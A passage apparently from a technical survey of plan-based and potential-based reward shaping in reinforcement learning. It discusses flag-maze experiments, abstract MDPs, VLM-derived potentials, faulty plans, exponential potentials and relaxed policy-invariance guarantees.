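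The planner runs once, before training, and influences the learner only through these rewards. The agent still chooses among eight directions of movement and must learn how to cross each room. Unlike the agents of Illanes and colleagues, it needs no separately trained skills.

In *Knowledge-Based Reward Shaping with Knowledge Revision in Reinforcement Learning*, Efthymiadis (2014) multiplies the plan step by a scaling factor so that plans of different lengths can have the same highest potential. Scaling can also keep the potentials below the goal reward, as Müller and Kudenko's analysis requires.

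The 2008 formula gives a potential of 16 to a goal state reached with all six flags. This breaks a rule that Grześ worked out in 2017, that terminal states need a potential of zero. The leftover potential is at most 16, which is small in Efthymiadis's version of the maze, where each flag is worth 100. It also favours finishing the plan, which is the best behaviour here.

### States that the plan leaves out

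Seven areas and 64 possible sets of flags make 448 abstract states, and the plan passes through 17 of them. The designer has to choose a potential for the other 431. The simplest choice is zero, but Grześ and Kudenko kept the potential of the last plan state the agent had visited.

Suppose the agent has just taken flag C in room C, at step 3. The plan leads on to room E, but the agent goes back into hall B, makes one move there and returns. No state in the plan has the robot in hall B with only flag C, so the agent is off the plan until it returns. Its shaping rewards are:

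| Move | Potential zero off the plan | Last plan potential kept |
|---|---|---|
| From room C into hall B | −3.00 | −0.03 |
| Within hall B | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| From hall B back to room C | +2.97 | −0.03 |
| Discounted total | −0.089 | −0.089 |

The totals are equal because the potentials in between cancel, whatever their values, but the timing differs. If the potential is zero off the plan, the agent loses 3 at once and recovers nearly all of it when it returns, but early in training it has not learned that it can. If the Q-values start at zero and the learning rate is 0.1, the Q-value for leaving drops to −0.3 after one attempt, compared with −0.003 if the agent keeps its potential. The immediate penalty also grows along the plan, so the agent would lose 12 by leaving from step 12.

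Grześ and Kudenko decided against giving states outside the plan a potential of zero because a plan may contain an impossible step. An agent that reaches such a step cannot go forward, and it may stay where it is because every way out is penalized. If the agent keeps its last potential instead, leaving the plan is penalized no more than any other move that makes no progress.

It does not guide the agent to its next step, though. Suppose the agent enters room B from hall B at step 1 and takes flag B first. It cannot put the flag back, so it can no longer reach the states at steps 2 to 9, in which it does not yet hold flag B. It can collect flags C, E and F without any shaping reward for its progress. When it re-enters hall B with four flags, its potential rises from 1 to 11 and it earns $0.99 \times 11 - 1 = 9.89$. Collecting the flags in this order also takes 16 actions, so a planner that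 only counts actions could have produced this plan instead. The agent goes without guidance for nine abstract actions only because the planner returned the other plan.

An agent can reach the same off-plan state from different plan steps, which would make the state's potential depend on the route. To limit this, the program stores the highest potential each off-plan state has had and uses it from then on. For example, if the agent takes flag F before flag E at step 4, the program stores a potential of 4 for being in room E with flags C and F. On a later trip, the agent might skip flag C at first, return for it, and reach the same state from one with a potential of 2. The agent then earns a shaping reward of $0.99 \times 4 - 2 = 1.96$. The stored values can only rise and never exceed 16, so they eventually settle. Until then, the potential changes during training, which Devlin and Kudenko's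 2012 theorem allows.

### What a correct plan achieved

The main experiment used SARSA, a model-free method. It differs from Q-learning only in using the entry for the action that the agent actually takes at the next state, instead of the highest entry there. The learning rate was 0.1, $\gamma$ was 0.99, and the share of random actions fell from 30% to 1% over training. Grześ and Kudenko compared the plan potential with four alternatives: no shaping, a potential equal to the number of flags held, a potential equal to that number plus the plan step, and a potential from an abstract MDP. They ran each version ten times.

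Without shaping, no run learned to collect more than one flag. The agent took flag D, which is in the same room as the goal, and then went to the goal. At $\gamma = 0.99$, six flags are worth more than one as long as collecting them adds no more than 178 moves, so discounting does not justify stopping at one. The agent probably learned the one-flag route because it found that short route early, whereas the reward for a long route has to pass back through many more moves.

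Only the plan potential and the plan-plus-flags potential ever led the agent to collect all six flags, and neither did so in every run. Grześ and Kudenko report average rewards but not the number of successful runs, so the method's reliability is hard to judge. Counting flags alone was not enough because it draws the agent to the nearest flag, regardless of the order in which it should collect them.

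They repeated the experiment with DynaQ, a model-based method. DynaQ learns where each action leads and what reward it brings, and uses this model to make extra simulated updates between real moves. Without shaping, it collected an average of 5.4 of the six flags. With the plan potential, or the plan-plus-flags potential, it collected all six in all ten runs. The plan therefore made much less difference to a learner that could pass rewards back efficiently. The maze suited DynaQ because it was deterministic, so DynaQ needed to try each move only once to know the result.

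### One path or many

A plan marks a single route. Marthi (2007), in *Automatic shaping and decomposition of reward functions*, had proposed learning a shaped reward from a broader description, consisting of abstract states and actions that last several time steps. The method estimates what the abstract actions do, solves the resulting abstract MDP, and uses its value function as the potential. Grześ and Kudenko gave it the same knowledge as the planner. Their abstract actions were deterministic, so they skipped the estimation and computed the values by repeating

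$$V_{k+1}(z) = \max_{z'}\,[R_{zz'} + \gamma V_k(z')]$$

until they settled. Here $z'$ ranges over the abstract states that the agent can reach from $z$ in one abstract action, and $R_{zz'}$ is the reward for getting there. The potential is then $\Phi(s) = V(f_{abs}(s))$.

This gives every abstract state its own value, so the potential rises along many routes to the goal. For the delivery robot, with a goal reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.95$, the lobby and the corridor would each have a value of 1 and the depot 0.95, if the model includes both routes. A plan through the lobby would raise only the lobby's potential.

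In the flag maze, SARSA did worse with the abstract MDP than with the plan or even with less informed methods. Grześ and Kudenko examined one run of each to see why. The agent visited 202 abstract states and 6,876 detailed ones with the abstract MDP, compared with 106 and 3,141 with the plan. They concluded that the agent had tried too many promising routes, none of them often enough for the reward at the end to propagate back to its first moves, so it settled on the short trip with flag D. They suggested extracting the best path from the abstract MDP and using it like a plan, but did not test this.

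A single pair of runs is weak evidence, and the size of the potentials may also have affected the result. Grześ and Kudenko set the abstract reward and discount so that neighbouring values would differ by about 1, as plan steps do. A discounted value $v$ shrinks by $(1-\gamma)v$ per step, so an abstract discount of 0.98, for example, requires values around 50. Wiewiora's equivalence implies that high potentials act like high initial Q-values, which make an agent explore widely. The plan's potentials were only between 0 and 16.

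Later results in the same kind of maze favour the abstract MDP more. Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko (2014) report in *Knowledge Revision for Reinforcement Learning with Abstract MDPs* that an agent whose potential came from an abstract MDP never ran out of guidance, even when the model listed flags that did not exist. A plan-based agent gets no further guidance once it cannot reach the next step. Efthymiadis also found that the abstract discount factor could "make or break" the shaping, and that 0.9 clearly outperformed the other values tried, including 0.8 and 0.99.

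In another experiment, two agents shared the maze, each with shaping that ignored the other. With individual plans, one agent collected all the flags while the other gave up and went to the goal. With abstract MDPs, the two did about as well as agents following a joint plan made centrally.

The learner, as well as the discount, may explain the difference from 2008. Efthymiadis used SARSA with eligibility traces, which pass each reward back over several recent moves. This addresses the weakness that Grześ and Kudenko blamed for the failure. Their own DynaQ results also suggest this, since the abstract MDP was among the potentials that helped DynaQ learn fastest. A single path therefore seems most useful when the plan is good and the learner passes rewards back slowly. Broad guidance is better when the agent may have to leave the plan.

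Broad guidance takes more computation. A STRIPS planner does not have to list every abstract state, while some of Efthymiadis's abstract MDPs had more than 100,000 states and took between 5 and 17 minutes to solve. But an abstract MDP can represent costs and probabilities, which most STRIPS planners ignore.

Efthymiadis used values from an abstract MDP to shape rewards in a simulation of a small drone that searches a building for a person. Rooms off the safe route carried a 40–60% chance of detection, and corridors 70–90%. In one example, the abstract values were 30 to 40 for safe areas and 4 to 10 for dangerous ones. Drones with a correct abstract MDP learned a good policy well before 3,000 episodes, while unshaped drones still had not learned one by then. After 15,000 episodes, all the drones performed equally well, as policy invariance predicts.

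The potential helped the drone avoid danger sooner, but the task already included a penalty for detection. A potential cannot supply a penalty that the task lacks. This also holds for potentials that a designer computes from distances in a safety game.

### Potentials without a written model

A plan and an abstract MDP both require someone to write down the actions and the abstraction map. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* replaces this work with a vision-language model (VLM), a neural network that gives text answers to questions about images. A person supplies a short description of the goal, such as "Open a drawer."

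The robot first explores for 10,000 steps without guidance while the program saves camera images. After that, every 4,000 steps, the program draws 20 random pairs of images and asks the VLM which image in each pair is closer to the goal. The VLM can also answer that there is no difference. A smaller network learns a score $r$ for each image, so that

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{e^{r(i)}}{e^{r(i)} + e^{r(j)}}$$

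fits the answers. The potential is $0.9\,\sigma(r)$, where $\sigma$ maps any score to a number between 0 and 1, and terminal states have a potential of zero. If one image scores 1 and another 0, the formula predicts that the VLM prefers the first 73% of the time, and their potentials are 0.66 and 0.45. The factor 0.9 keeps every potential below the goal reward of 1. Whenever the scores change, the program recomputes the shaping rewards it has stored. A training run of a million steps uses about 5,000 comparisons.

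The researchers tested the method on seven tasks with simulated robot arms, with five runs per task. Four tasks involved a button, a window, a drawer and a door on a table, and three took place in a cluttered kitchen. They used two small VLMs, with 16 and 8 billion parameters. To check the VLMs' answers, they had each one compare 10,000 ordered pairs of images per task. Accuracy ranged from 47.7% for the drawer to 75.3% for the kitchen's microwave, compared with 49.5% for always choosing the first image. In the four table tasks, the VLM chose the second image at least 80% of the time, although each pair appeared in both orders.

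Even so, the shaped agents learned faster than unshaped ones in all seven tasks, though only slightly for the drawer and the door, where the answers were no better than chance. For the button and the window, every run converged towards the optimal policy within 200,000 steps. Learning in the kitchen was slower and less reliable. Adding the learned score directly to the reward, instead of using it as a potential, made the agents do worse on three tasks, and in some cases they settled on poor policies. Using the score as a potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged, which helps when the source of knowledge is often wrong.

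To measure how much accuracy matters, one experiment replaced the VLM with a program that gave correct answers at a chosen rate, and trained 20 agents per rate on the door task. Agents learned clearly faster at 60% accuracy and above. Below 50%, they tended to start more slowly than agents trained without shaping, but even with every answer wrong they eventually did better. The paper suggests that misleading shaping may still make exploration more efficient. If so, the small gains for the drawer and the door are not evidence that the VLM supplied useful knowledge.

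The method still needs some expert work. For the kitchen tasks, the researchers told the VLM to judge the object's state first and the gripper's distance second, and they clarified two of the goal descriptions. For the table tasks, they removed coloured markers from the images.

Comparing images also loses information that a plan contains. A plan can specify that the robot must grip the handle before it pulls, but two images may not show whether a firm grip on a closed door is better than a loose grip on a door that is slightly open. Mistakes are also harder to correct, because a mistaken preference becomes part of a network's weights, whereas someone can find and fix a false precondition in a written model.

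For the delivery robot, the description "Reach the goal room" would not lead a VLM to score the lobby above the forbidden corridor. The owners could add the prohibition to the description, but at best this would help the robot find the permitted route sooner.

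## What happens when the plan is wrong or too long?

Until someone notices and corrects a mistake in the written model, the learner earns extra reward for following a plan that does not fit its environment. *Using Incomplete and Incorrect Plans to Shape Reinforcement Learning* (Müller, Berg and Kudenko, 2023) describes several ways a plan can be wrong. The table gives an example of each and its effect on an agent whose potential is its plan step.

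| Error | Example | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | The robot must recharge on the way, but the plan leaves this out | No shaping reward leads to the charging station |
| Impossible step | The plan goes through a door that does not exist | The potential stops rising until the agent finds a way round |
| Wrong order | The plan has the agent collect four pieces of wood before using any, but it can carry only one | The agent has to skip steps to make progress |
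| Ambiguous symbol | The plan asks for a key, but only one of the keys fits | The wrong key earns as much as the right one |
| Needless step | The plan leads past a key that opens nothing | The agent earns reward for a detour |

One model can contain several of these errors. *Leveraging Approximate Symbolic Models for Reinforcement Learning via Skill Diversity* (Guan, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2022) describes a household robot that has to fetch a key, recharge, unlock a door and go through it. Its owner may think that any key will open the door, may not know that the robot has to recharge, and may expect the door to stay open behind the robot when it actually closes. The planner then aims for a state in which the robot is in the last room and the door is open, and that state never occurs.

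### Why a correct optimum is not enough

None of these errors changes which policy is best, because of policy invariance, but a wrong plan can greatly increase the experience the learner needs to find that policy. Wiewiora's equivalence proof implies that a wrong plan affects a tabular learner in the same way as wrong initial Q-values, which the learner has to correct entry by entry.

Correcting a bad guess from the plan can be slow. With a learning rate of 0.1, each visit removes a tenth of an entry's error if its target value is correct, so removing 90% of the error takes 22 visits. The target is usually wrong too, because it depends on entries for the next state, which also contain the plan's guess. Most training programs, including the one for the flag maze, reduce the share of random actions over time, so an agent that hasn't corrected a bad guess early has few chances to do so later.

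### Four faulty plans in the flag maze

Grześ and Kudenko tested four kinds of faulty plan in their maze with six flags. First, they opened a door between rooms E and B that was missing from the planner's knowledge, so the plan still took the longer route through room C and hall B. This did no harm because the shaping rewards favoured the shortcut. An agent in room E with three flags is at step 6 of the plan, and room B is step 9, so going through the new door earns a shaping reward of $0.99 \times 9 - 6 = 2.91$ in one move, compared with 0.93 for the planned move into room C.

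The opposite error did much more damage. When the planner assumed a door between E and B where the maze had a wall, the result was "destructive" for SARSA. Grześ and Kudenko do not explain why, but the shaping rewards may be the reason. If the rest of the plan stayed the same, room B was now step 7. The agent could still reach it through room C and hall B, but it lost 0.06 on every move along the way. If the walk took more than 15 moves, the total shaping reward was negative. The model-based DynaQ came close to the best policy, and did better with the faulty plan than with no shaping or with a potential that only counted flags.

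In the third test, the planner was missing the requirement to include flag B. The agent could still find the flag by exploring, but if the abstraction map records flag B, picking it up takes the agent off the plan, and the potential stops rising for the rest of the episode. Only DynaQ with the plan potential learned to do better than the incomplete plan.

For the last plan, Grześ and Kudenko merged the two halls into one. The plan included every flag but collected them in the order B, A, C, E, F, D, which makes the agent walk further than necessary. A planner that ignores distance can easily produce such a plan. Only DynaQ with the plan-plus-flags potential improved on this plan, perhaps because counting flags also rewards the agent for collecting a nearby flag out of order.

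Failing to improve on a plan that collects five flags, or six by a longer route, is fairly mild, since unshaped SARSA agents in the original maze never learned to collect more than one. Grześ and Kudenko concluded that plan-based shaping still gave the best results overall, and that an acceptable policy is often enough. However, they printed a graph only for the first test, so readers cannot tell how badly SARSA did with the false door.

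### Letting the agent correct the model

In *Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping*, Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko (2016) had the agent use its experience to correct the planner's model. They studied plans containing flags that do not exist. Their program keeps a confidence value for each flag in the plan. After every episode, it calculates this value by dividing the number of episodes in which the agent found the flag by the number in which it did not. For example, if the agent has found a flag in one episode out of five, the value is 0.25. The program marks a flag for checking if its value is below 0.3.

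The next time the agent enters the room where that flag should be, it searches the room without updating its Q-values, because the search path would distort its policy. It tries every action once in every cell it reaches. When it runs out of untried actions in a cell, or steps out of the room, the simulator moves it back to the last cell with an untried action. If the agent finds the flag, the program resets the confidence value. If it has tried every action without finding the flag, the program deletes the flag from the model, and the planner computes a new plan. The program makes no checks in the first few hundred episodes, when the agent often misses real flags too.

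One false entry in the model can make the plan much longer. Suppose the maze contains only flag A, but the model also lists flag C. The plan then has nine actions, and the first five take the agent to room C and back. After the program deletes flag C, the new plan has four actions.

Efthymiadis and colleagues tested the method with plans that included one, two or three non-existent flags, and later up to eight. They ran each faulty plan ten times, training SARSA agents with eligibility traces for 50,000 episodes per run. Agents that kept the faulty plan performed below the optimum throughout, so policy invariance did not help them in that time. Agents that could revise the model matched those with a correct plan after a few hundred episodes.

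The experiments did not include an unshaped agent, so they do not show whether a faulty plan is worse than no plan. Efthymiadis and colleagues say it sometimes is worse, citing the 2008 tests.

The same method can also add missing knowledge. Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko (2013), in *Overcoming Erroneous Domain Knowledge in Plan-Based Reward Shaping*, gave agents plans that omitted some flags. When an agent found a missing flag, the program added it to the model and called the planner again. These agents also caught up with correctly informed ones within a few hundred episodes, but agents without revision did not. This solves the problem of the missing flag B for a model-free learner.

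Revision worked so well partly because the errors were simple. Each flag exists independently of the others, so the program could delete or add one without checking the rest of the model. The 2016 paper leaves plans with steps in the wrong order to future work, and its experiments did not include false doors, which had harmed SARSA the most. The search also relies on a simulator that can return the agent to an earlier position, and on actions that always have the same result. Efthymiadis and Kudenko later noted that the method could not handle non-deterministic tasks, and turned to abstract MDPs. For physical robots, the 2016 paper suggests a search guided by sensors, because trying every action in every part of a room could be dangerous for the robot.

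### Plans that conflict with each other

A plan can be correct for one agent and still fail when another agent has a similar plan. Devlin and Kudenko, in *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2016), placed two agents in the flag maze. Each agent observed only its own position and the flags it had picked up. When both had reached the goal, each received 100 for every flag the pair had collected. Some pairs followed a joint plan that divided the flags. In other pairs, each agent had a plan made as if it were alone, so both plans included all six flags. If both agents follow such plans, they meet at the second planned flag, and the agent that doesn't get it loses its guidance.

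Over 30 runs, pairs of agents with a joint plan consistently learned to collect all six flags. Pairs with individual plans typically ended up like Efthymiadis's pairs, with one agent going straight to the goal. The team still got all the flags but took longer, so the discounted reward was lower. Occasionally, the first agent took the last one or two flags in the other's plan. Even conflicting plans gave better results than no shaping.

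With several agents, the invariance theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies in which no agent would gain by changing only its own. But a task can have several equilibria, some much better for the team than others, and the theorem does not determine which one the agents will reach.

Devlin and Kudenko tried several remedies. When they made the reward competitive, the first agent began to collect flags, but the teams no longer collected all six. Both agents followed their plans for two or three flags and then went to the goal, because the next flag was often already gone. Starting all Q-values at 600, the highest possible reward, made the agents explore more. Pairs with individual plans then sometimes learned to divide the flags well, though the average improvement was not quite statistically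 significant ($p = 0.064$). This method also took much longer, and they completed only one run with twelve flags.

Reducing the conflict helped more reliably. When each agent planned for only four flags, two of which were in both plans, the pairs learned faster and, if their Q-values started at zero, ended with better policies. But writing such plans requires the agents to share information, which individual planning was meant to avoid. A change in the task had a similar effect. With twelve flags and a third agent starting in the middle of the maze, agents with individual plans divided the flags sensibly because most flags were clearly closest to one of them.

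### Why long plans lose their pull

A plan can also be too long to be useful, even if every step is correct. In the original method, each completed step raises the potential by the same amount. Müller and colleagues calculated how this affects an agent that has just moved from plan step $i$ to step $i+1$ and then makes $n$ more moves without reaching another subgoal. Over these $n+1$ moves, the potentials in between cancel, and the discounted shaping rewards add up to

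$$\gamma^{\,n+1}\,\Phi_{i+1} - \Phi_i$$

This total stays at or above zero as long as

$$n \le \log_\gamma\!\left(\frac{\Phi_i}{\Phi_{i+1}}\right) - 1$$

If the agent explores for longer than this, it loses more shaping reward than it gained by reaching the subgoal. Early in training, before it has found the goal, it may therefore learn to avoid the subgoal.

With a linear potential, the ratio $\Phi_i/\Phi_{i+1}$ is $i/(i+1)$, which gets closer to 1 as the plan goes on, so the limit on $n$ shrinks. Multiplying all potentials by a constant does not help, because the ratio stays the same. Müller and colleagues instead propose a potential that grows exponentially,

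$$\Phi(s) = R_G\,\frac{b^{\,\mathit{step}(s)}}{b^{\,|P|}}$$

where $R_G$ is the goal reward, $|P|$ the number of steps in the plan and $b$ a base that the designer chooses. Terminal states keep a potential of zero. The ratio is now $1/b$ at every step, so the limit stays constant. For $\gamma = 0.99$, the approximate numbers of moves are:

| Subgoal just reached | Linear potential | Exponential, $b = 2$ | Exponential, $b = 32$ |
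|---|---|---|---|
| From step 1 to step 2 | 68 | 68 | 344 |
| From step 5 to step 6 | 17 | 68 | 344 |
| From step 10 to step 11 | 8 | 68 | 344 |
| From step 20 to step 21 | 4 | 68 | 344 |

Under the linear potential, even completing a step eventually stops earning a positive reward. The move from step 99 to step 100 earns $0.99 \times 100 - 99 = 0$, and every later step earns a negative reward. A higher $\gamma$ would allow longer plans, but it could also change which policy is best. With the exponential potential, every completed step earns a positive reward as long as $b$ is greater than $1/\gamma$, which is about 1.01 here.

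The calculation shows when the shaping rewards turn into a loss, but it doesn't show that learning must then fail. Some SARSA agents learned to complete the 16-step plan in the flag maze, even though the limit near the end of the plan was only 5 or 6 moves. The limit probably matters most when subgoals are far apart or when errors in the plan force the agent to search for a way forward.

### Learning several ways to reach a subgoal

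Guan and colleagues deal with faulty plans differently. Their method, ASGRL (Approximate Symbolic-Model Guided Reinforcement Learning), looks for landmarks rather than following any particular plan. Landmarks are facts that must become true in every valid plan, and ASGRL also looks for the order in which they must become true. In the household task, having a key and having the door open are landmarks.

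For each landmark, the agent learns several skills, each with its own policy. Using more than one compensates for what the symbols leave out. The quickest way to open the door leaves the robot with an empty battery, and a single skill would learn exactly that. To make the skills differ, ASGRL gives skill $z$ the following reward for reaching a state $s$ in which the landmark is true:

$$R(s) = R_{\mathcal{L}} + \alpha \log p(z \mid s)$$

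Here $R_{\mathcal{L}}$ is usually 1, and $p(z \mid s)$ is the share of arrivals in $s$ that come from skill $z$. If no other skill ends in $s$, the share is 1 and the logarithm is 0, so the skill receives the full reward. If two skills end there equally often, each loses $0.69\alpha$. The method keeps this penalty smaller than 1, so reaching the landmark always earns some reward. One skill might then open the door with an empty battery and another with a full one. A separate learner, the meta-controller, finds out by trial and error which skill to use for each landmark.

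The method can work with a model that has missing or ambiguous facts, but the order of the facts in at least one symbolic plan must match some real route to the goal. Guan and colleagues tested the method, called ASGRL, in three small environments, with ten runs per method. ASGRL solved every task with high success rates. All the other methods failed, including plain Q-learning and potential-based shaping that used the number of landmarks reached as the potential.

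Müller and colleagues dispute the result for shaping. They reused the code for ASGRL and based their settings on those of Guan and colleagues, but kept the potential at or below the goal reward and set it to zero whenever an episode ended, including at the time limit. With these changes, shaping with a linear potential worked about as well as ASGRL on the simpler tasks. Even plain Q-learning did well on one task where Guan and colleagues had reported failure, once it reduced exploration after each success instead of each episode. Part of the earlier gap therefore seems to have come from how the competing methods were set up.

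### Four tasks with imperfect plans

Müller and colleagues compared the methods on four tasks, with ten random seeds per method and a budget of 500,000 training steps. All the agents used tabular Q-learning with $\gamma = 0.99$ and trained repeatedly on stored successful trajectories. The exponential potential had a base of 32.

The Mario task is a two-level grid in which the agent has to fetch two keys from the lower level and open a door on the upper one. The ladder breaks after one use, so the agent must go down through a tube and save the ladder for the way back. The plan omits the tube and one of the keys, and sends the agent down the ladder, which would leave it stuck on the lower level.

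In the household task, the robot opens two doors with two different keys and recharges before it reaches the goal. The plan has the right steps but does not distinguish between keys. A second version of the plan adds ten unnecessary steps, which lead the robot around the first room to a key that opens nothing.

The crafting task resembles the game Minecraft. The agent has to make a wooden pickaxe, a stone pickaxe and finally a pair of shears to harvest grass. The episode ends if the agent enters a lake of lava. The plan starts by collecting four pieces of wood, then making three planks and two sticks, but the agent can carry only one of each item.

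| Task | Q-learning | ASGRL | Linear potential | Exponential potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | Did well | Usually slightly better | Usually slightly better | Usually slightly better |
| Household | Reliable in 40% of runs | More reliable than Q-learning | Reliable | Reliable, and faster than linear |
| Household, ten needless steps | Does not use the plan | Slightly slower than with the shorter plan | Success rate of zero | Best success rate |
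| Crafting | Never succeeded | Never succeeded | One run succeeded, unreliably | All ten runs reliable after 150,000 steps |

The needless steps hurt the linear potential because they push every useful step further along the plan. A subgoal that was step 4 becomes step 14, and after reaching it, the agent can explore for only about 6 moves before exploring stops being worthwhile, down from about 28. Every step in the first version of the plan is useful, and the linear agent solved the task with it, so the added length caused the failure, not the ambiguous keys.

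ASGRL failed at crafting because it works through the landmarks in order, and this plan's order is impossible. The agent cannot hold a second piece of wood until it has used the first. If a skill fails to reach its landmark, the attempt ends, so the agent never practises the later skills. Guan and colleagues had succeeded on a similar crafting task, but their plan only left out the need for more wood, and its order was possible. An agent with a plan potential can skip the steps it cannot complete, and its potential rises again when it reaches a later step.

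Letting the agent skip steps can be unsafe. Guan and colleagues point out that a symbolic model may include human preferences and safety constraints as well as facts about the task. If the ten extra steps in the household plan had been a detour around a hazard that the reward did not reflect, as the delivery robot's permitted route is, the exponential agent would still have learned to skip them. ASGRL would have kept the detour because it tries to reach as many subgoals as it can before the goal.

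### What changes with a neural network

All four tasks were small enough for a table of Q-values, and the exponential potential may be harder to use without one. With a base of 32 and a plan of ten steps, the potential at step 1 is the goal reward divided by $32^9$, or about $3 \times 10^{-14}$ of it. An agent with a table can use such a small reward, because most of the other entries are still zero and it only has to pick the highest one. In a neural network, errors in the value estimates would hide the reward. A base of 2 would raise the potential at step 1 to 1/512 of the goal reward. In the household task, every base above $1/\gamma$ that Müller and colleagues tried led to success rates between 0.8 and 1.0, so a smaller base may be good enough.

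In experiments with a deep Q-network, Müller and Kudenko used exponential potentials that were not based on symbolic plans but were incomplete in ways that resemble faulty plans. In Mountain Car, the potential rose with the car's speed, although the car has to slow down to change direction. In Cart Pole, it depended on the pole's angle but did not account for the limited stretch of track on which the cart must stay. With a suitable offset, the agents learned good policies in both tasks. However, these potentials gave feedback on almost every move, whereas a plan potential may stay the same for hundreds of moves.

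Even a correct symbolic model does not always help a neural network much. In *Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning*, Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) trained PPO agents on nine sets of problems from an international planning competition. Agents trained with potentials based on a planner's estimate of the remaining cost solved 41.6% of the problems on average, compared with 40.4% for agents rewarded only at the end. Shaping raised the share solved from 62.9% to 70.2% in Blocks but lowered it from 7.4% to 5.5% in Ferry. The solutions were also often much longer. With only three runs per method, the average difference is weak evidence of a benefit, and errors in the model cannot explain why it was so small.

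Some recent methods for neural networks depend more on a correct plan than the flag-maze method did. *Learning from Less* (2025) adds a fixed reward for each planned step but gives nothing if the agent skips a step or does the steps out of order. With the faulty crafting plan, this rule would stop rewarding the agent after the first piece of wood.

The closest test of wrong plans with neural networks used plans written by large language models. *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the models, when asked directly, produced incomplete plans that consistently failed to reach the goal, and that shaping rewards based on these plans did not help the learners. The researchers then added a program that checks the language model's output against a model of the task and returns feedback until the plan is valid, though not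 necessarily the shortest. The same work, also available as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Model-based Search* (2024), found that with the checked plans, PPO and A2C (another method that trains a neural network policy) needed significantly less experience in BabyAI, a set of grid tasks.

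## When is it worth risking the best policy for faster learning?

A guarantee about the optimal policy helps little if the learner never gets near that policy. The unshaped SARSA agents in the flag maze trained on the original reward, under which the optimal policy collects all six flags, but none learned to collect more than one. If training has to stop long before a learner converges, a designer may get better behaviour from a method that can change or exclude the optimal policy but finds a good one quickly. Such methods include adding rewards that are not potential-based and restricting the agent to actions or subtasks that belong to a plan.

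### What the guarantee is worth

Even under policy invariance, a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily (*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, 2026). In *A Synthesis of Automated Planning and Reinforcement Learning for Efficient, Robust Decision-Making*, Leonetti, Iocchi and Stone (2016) argue against shaping for physical robots in large environments. Potential-based shaping can speed up the search for the best policy, but because it rules out no behaviour, the search must still cover the entire environment. For a robot in an office building, that may take too long to be practical. Leonetti, Iocchi and Stone would rather keep the robot out of most of the building and accept that it may never find the best policy.

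Some practical evidence supports this. In *NFQ2.0* (2025), a neural network learns to bring a pole upright by controlling a cart. The shaped cost falls as the pole rises, which could favour a policy that lifts the pole quickly but takes longer to reach the target. Without this shaping, five training runs differed much more from one another. The paper advises against using the unshaped cost in industrial applications, at least when learning from scratch.

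There are still good reasons to keep the guarantee. It protects the designer from mistakes like the reward that sent the bicycle round in circles, and without it the designer has to find such mistakes another way. The argument about exploring everything also applies only to a learner that must find the exact optimum. In the run that Grześ and Kudenko examined, the agent with the plan potential visited 106 of the flag maze's 448 abstract states, leaving most unexplored, much as a restricted agent would.

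A better potential can also speed up learning without risking the best policy. In the crafting task, the exponential potential of Müller and colleagues succeeded reliably where the linear one did not. A designer can also help the learner without changing the reward. *NFQ2.0*, for example, also tried adding one episode from a known good policy to the initial training data. It therefore makes sense to try a well-scaled potential first, and to give up invariance only if learning is still too slow.

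### Preserving only where the agent ends up

In *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks*, Schubert, Oguz and Toussaint (2021) propose a weaker guarantee for tasks in which the agent has to reach some state and stay there. They define a task's optimal final volume as the smallest set of states in which an optimally controlled agent is certain to be after some finite time. A changed reward is final-volume-preserving if the agent that is optimal for it also ends up inside this set, though it may take a different route. Potential-based shaping always meets this condition, and so do many other rewards.

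Suppose the agent earns 1 for every move that ends in the goal region and 0 for every other move. The designer may replace the zeros with any rewards up to $\Delta$, a number below 1, as long as the discount factor is high enough. The proof compares two returns. An agent that stays outside the goal region for ever collects at most $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. An agent that reaches the region on move $t_0$ and stays there collects at least $\gamma^{t_0-1}/(1-\gamma)$. Going to the goal is therefore better if

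$$\gamma > \Delta^{1/(t_0-1)}$$

The theorem applies to the delivery robot's task if the robot can stay at the goal and earn 1 on every further move. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the corridor is then worth 17.1 and the permitted route 12.6. Suppose the designer adds 0.7 for every move that ends on the permitted route before the goal. Because the robot can reach the goal in four moves, the theorem requires $\gamma$ to exceed $0.7^{1/3} = 0.888$, and this condition is met. The permitted route is now worth 17.8, so it replaces the corridor as the best route and still ends at the goal. The owners would welcome this change, but the guarantee would also hold for rewards that lead the robot along a worse route.

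The theorem does not cover the original delivery task, which ends when the robot arrives. In that task, the robot could move back and forth along the permitted route forever and collect 0.7 per move, for a discounted total of 14, whereas arriving earns a single reward of 1.

#### Why potential-based rewards can cancel too early

Schubert and colleagues use a small example to show what an agent gains from the weaker guarantee. The agent starts in the middle of a row of positions and can move left, move right or grab. It earns a reward of 1 only if it grabs the flag, which is to the right of its starting position. The discount factor is 0.7. The agent has data from two episodes, one in which it always moved right and one in which it always moved left, so it has never grabbed the flag.

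The first designer gives the flag's position a potential of 0.5. Moving onto it earns $0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.35$. Moving off it loses 0.5, which discounting by one step reduces to 0.35, so the two cancel. The estimated values at the starting position therefore do not show whether left or right is better. A second designer gives a reward of 0.5 for every move that ends at the flag without a grab. Nothing cancels this reward, so the agent learns that moving right is better. Grabbing still earns twice as much as standing there, so the optimal agent ends up grabbing the flag.

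The cancellation depends on how the agent learns. The example assumes a learner that estimates the value of its current policy, which is to keep moving right, past the flag. A tabular Q-learner initialized with zeros would instead use the highest Q-value at the flag's position. That value is still 0 because the agent has not yet tried grabbing, so the Q-value for moving onto the flag becomes positive.

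*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) gives a similar reason for not using PPO with potential-based shaping. PPO usually adds up rewards over several steps when it evaluates an action, so the potentials in between cancel before they can affect learning. However, Khabibullaev and Dandekar's PPO agents learned faster with the shortest-path potential in the lava grid, which suggests that the cancellation is incomplete in practice.

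#### Pushing a box

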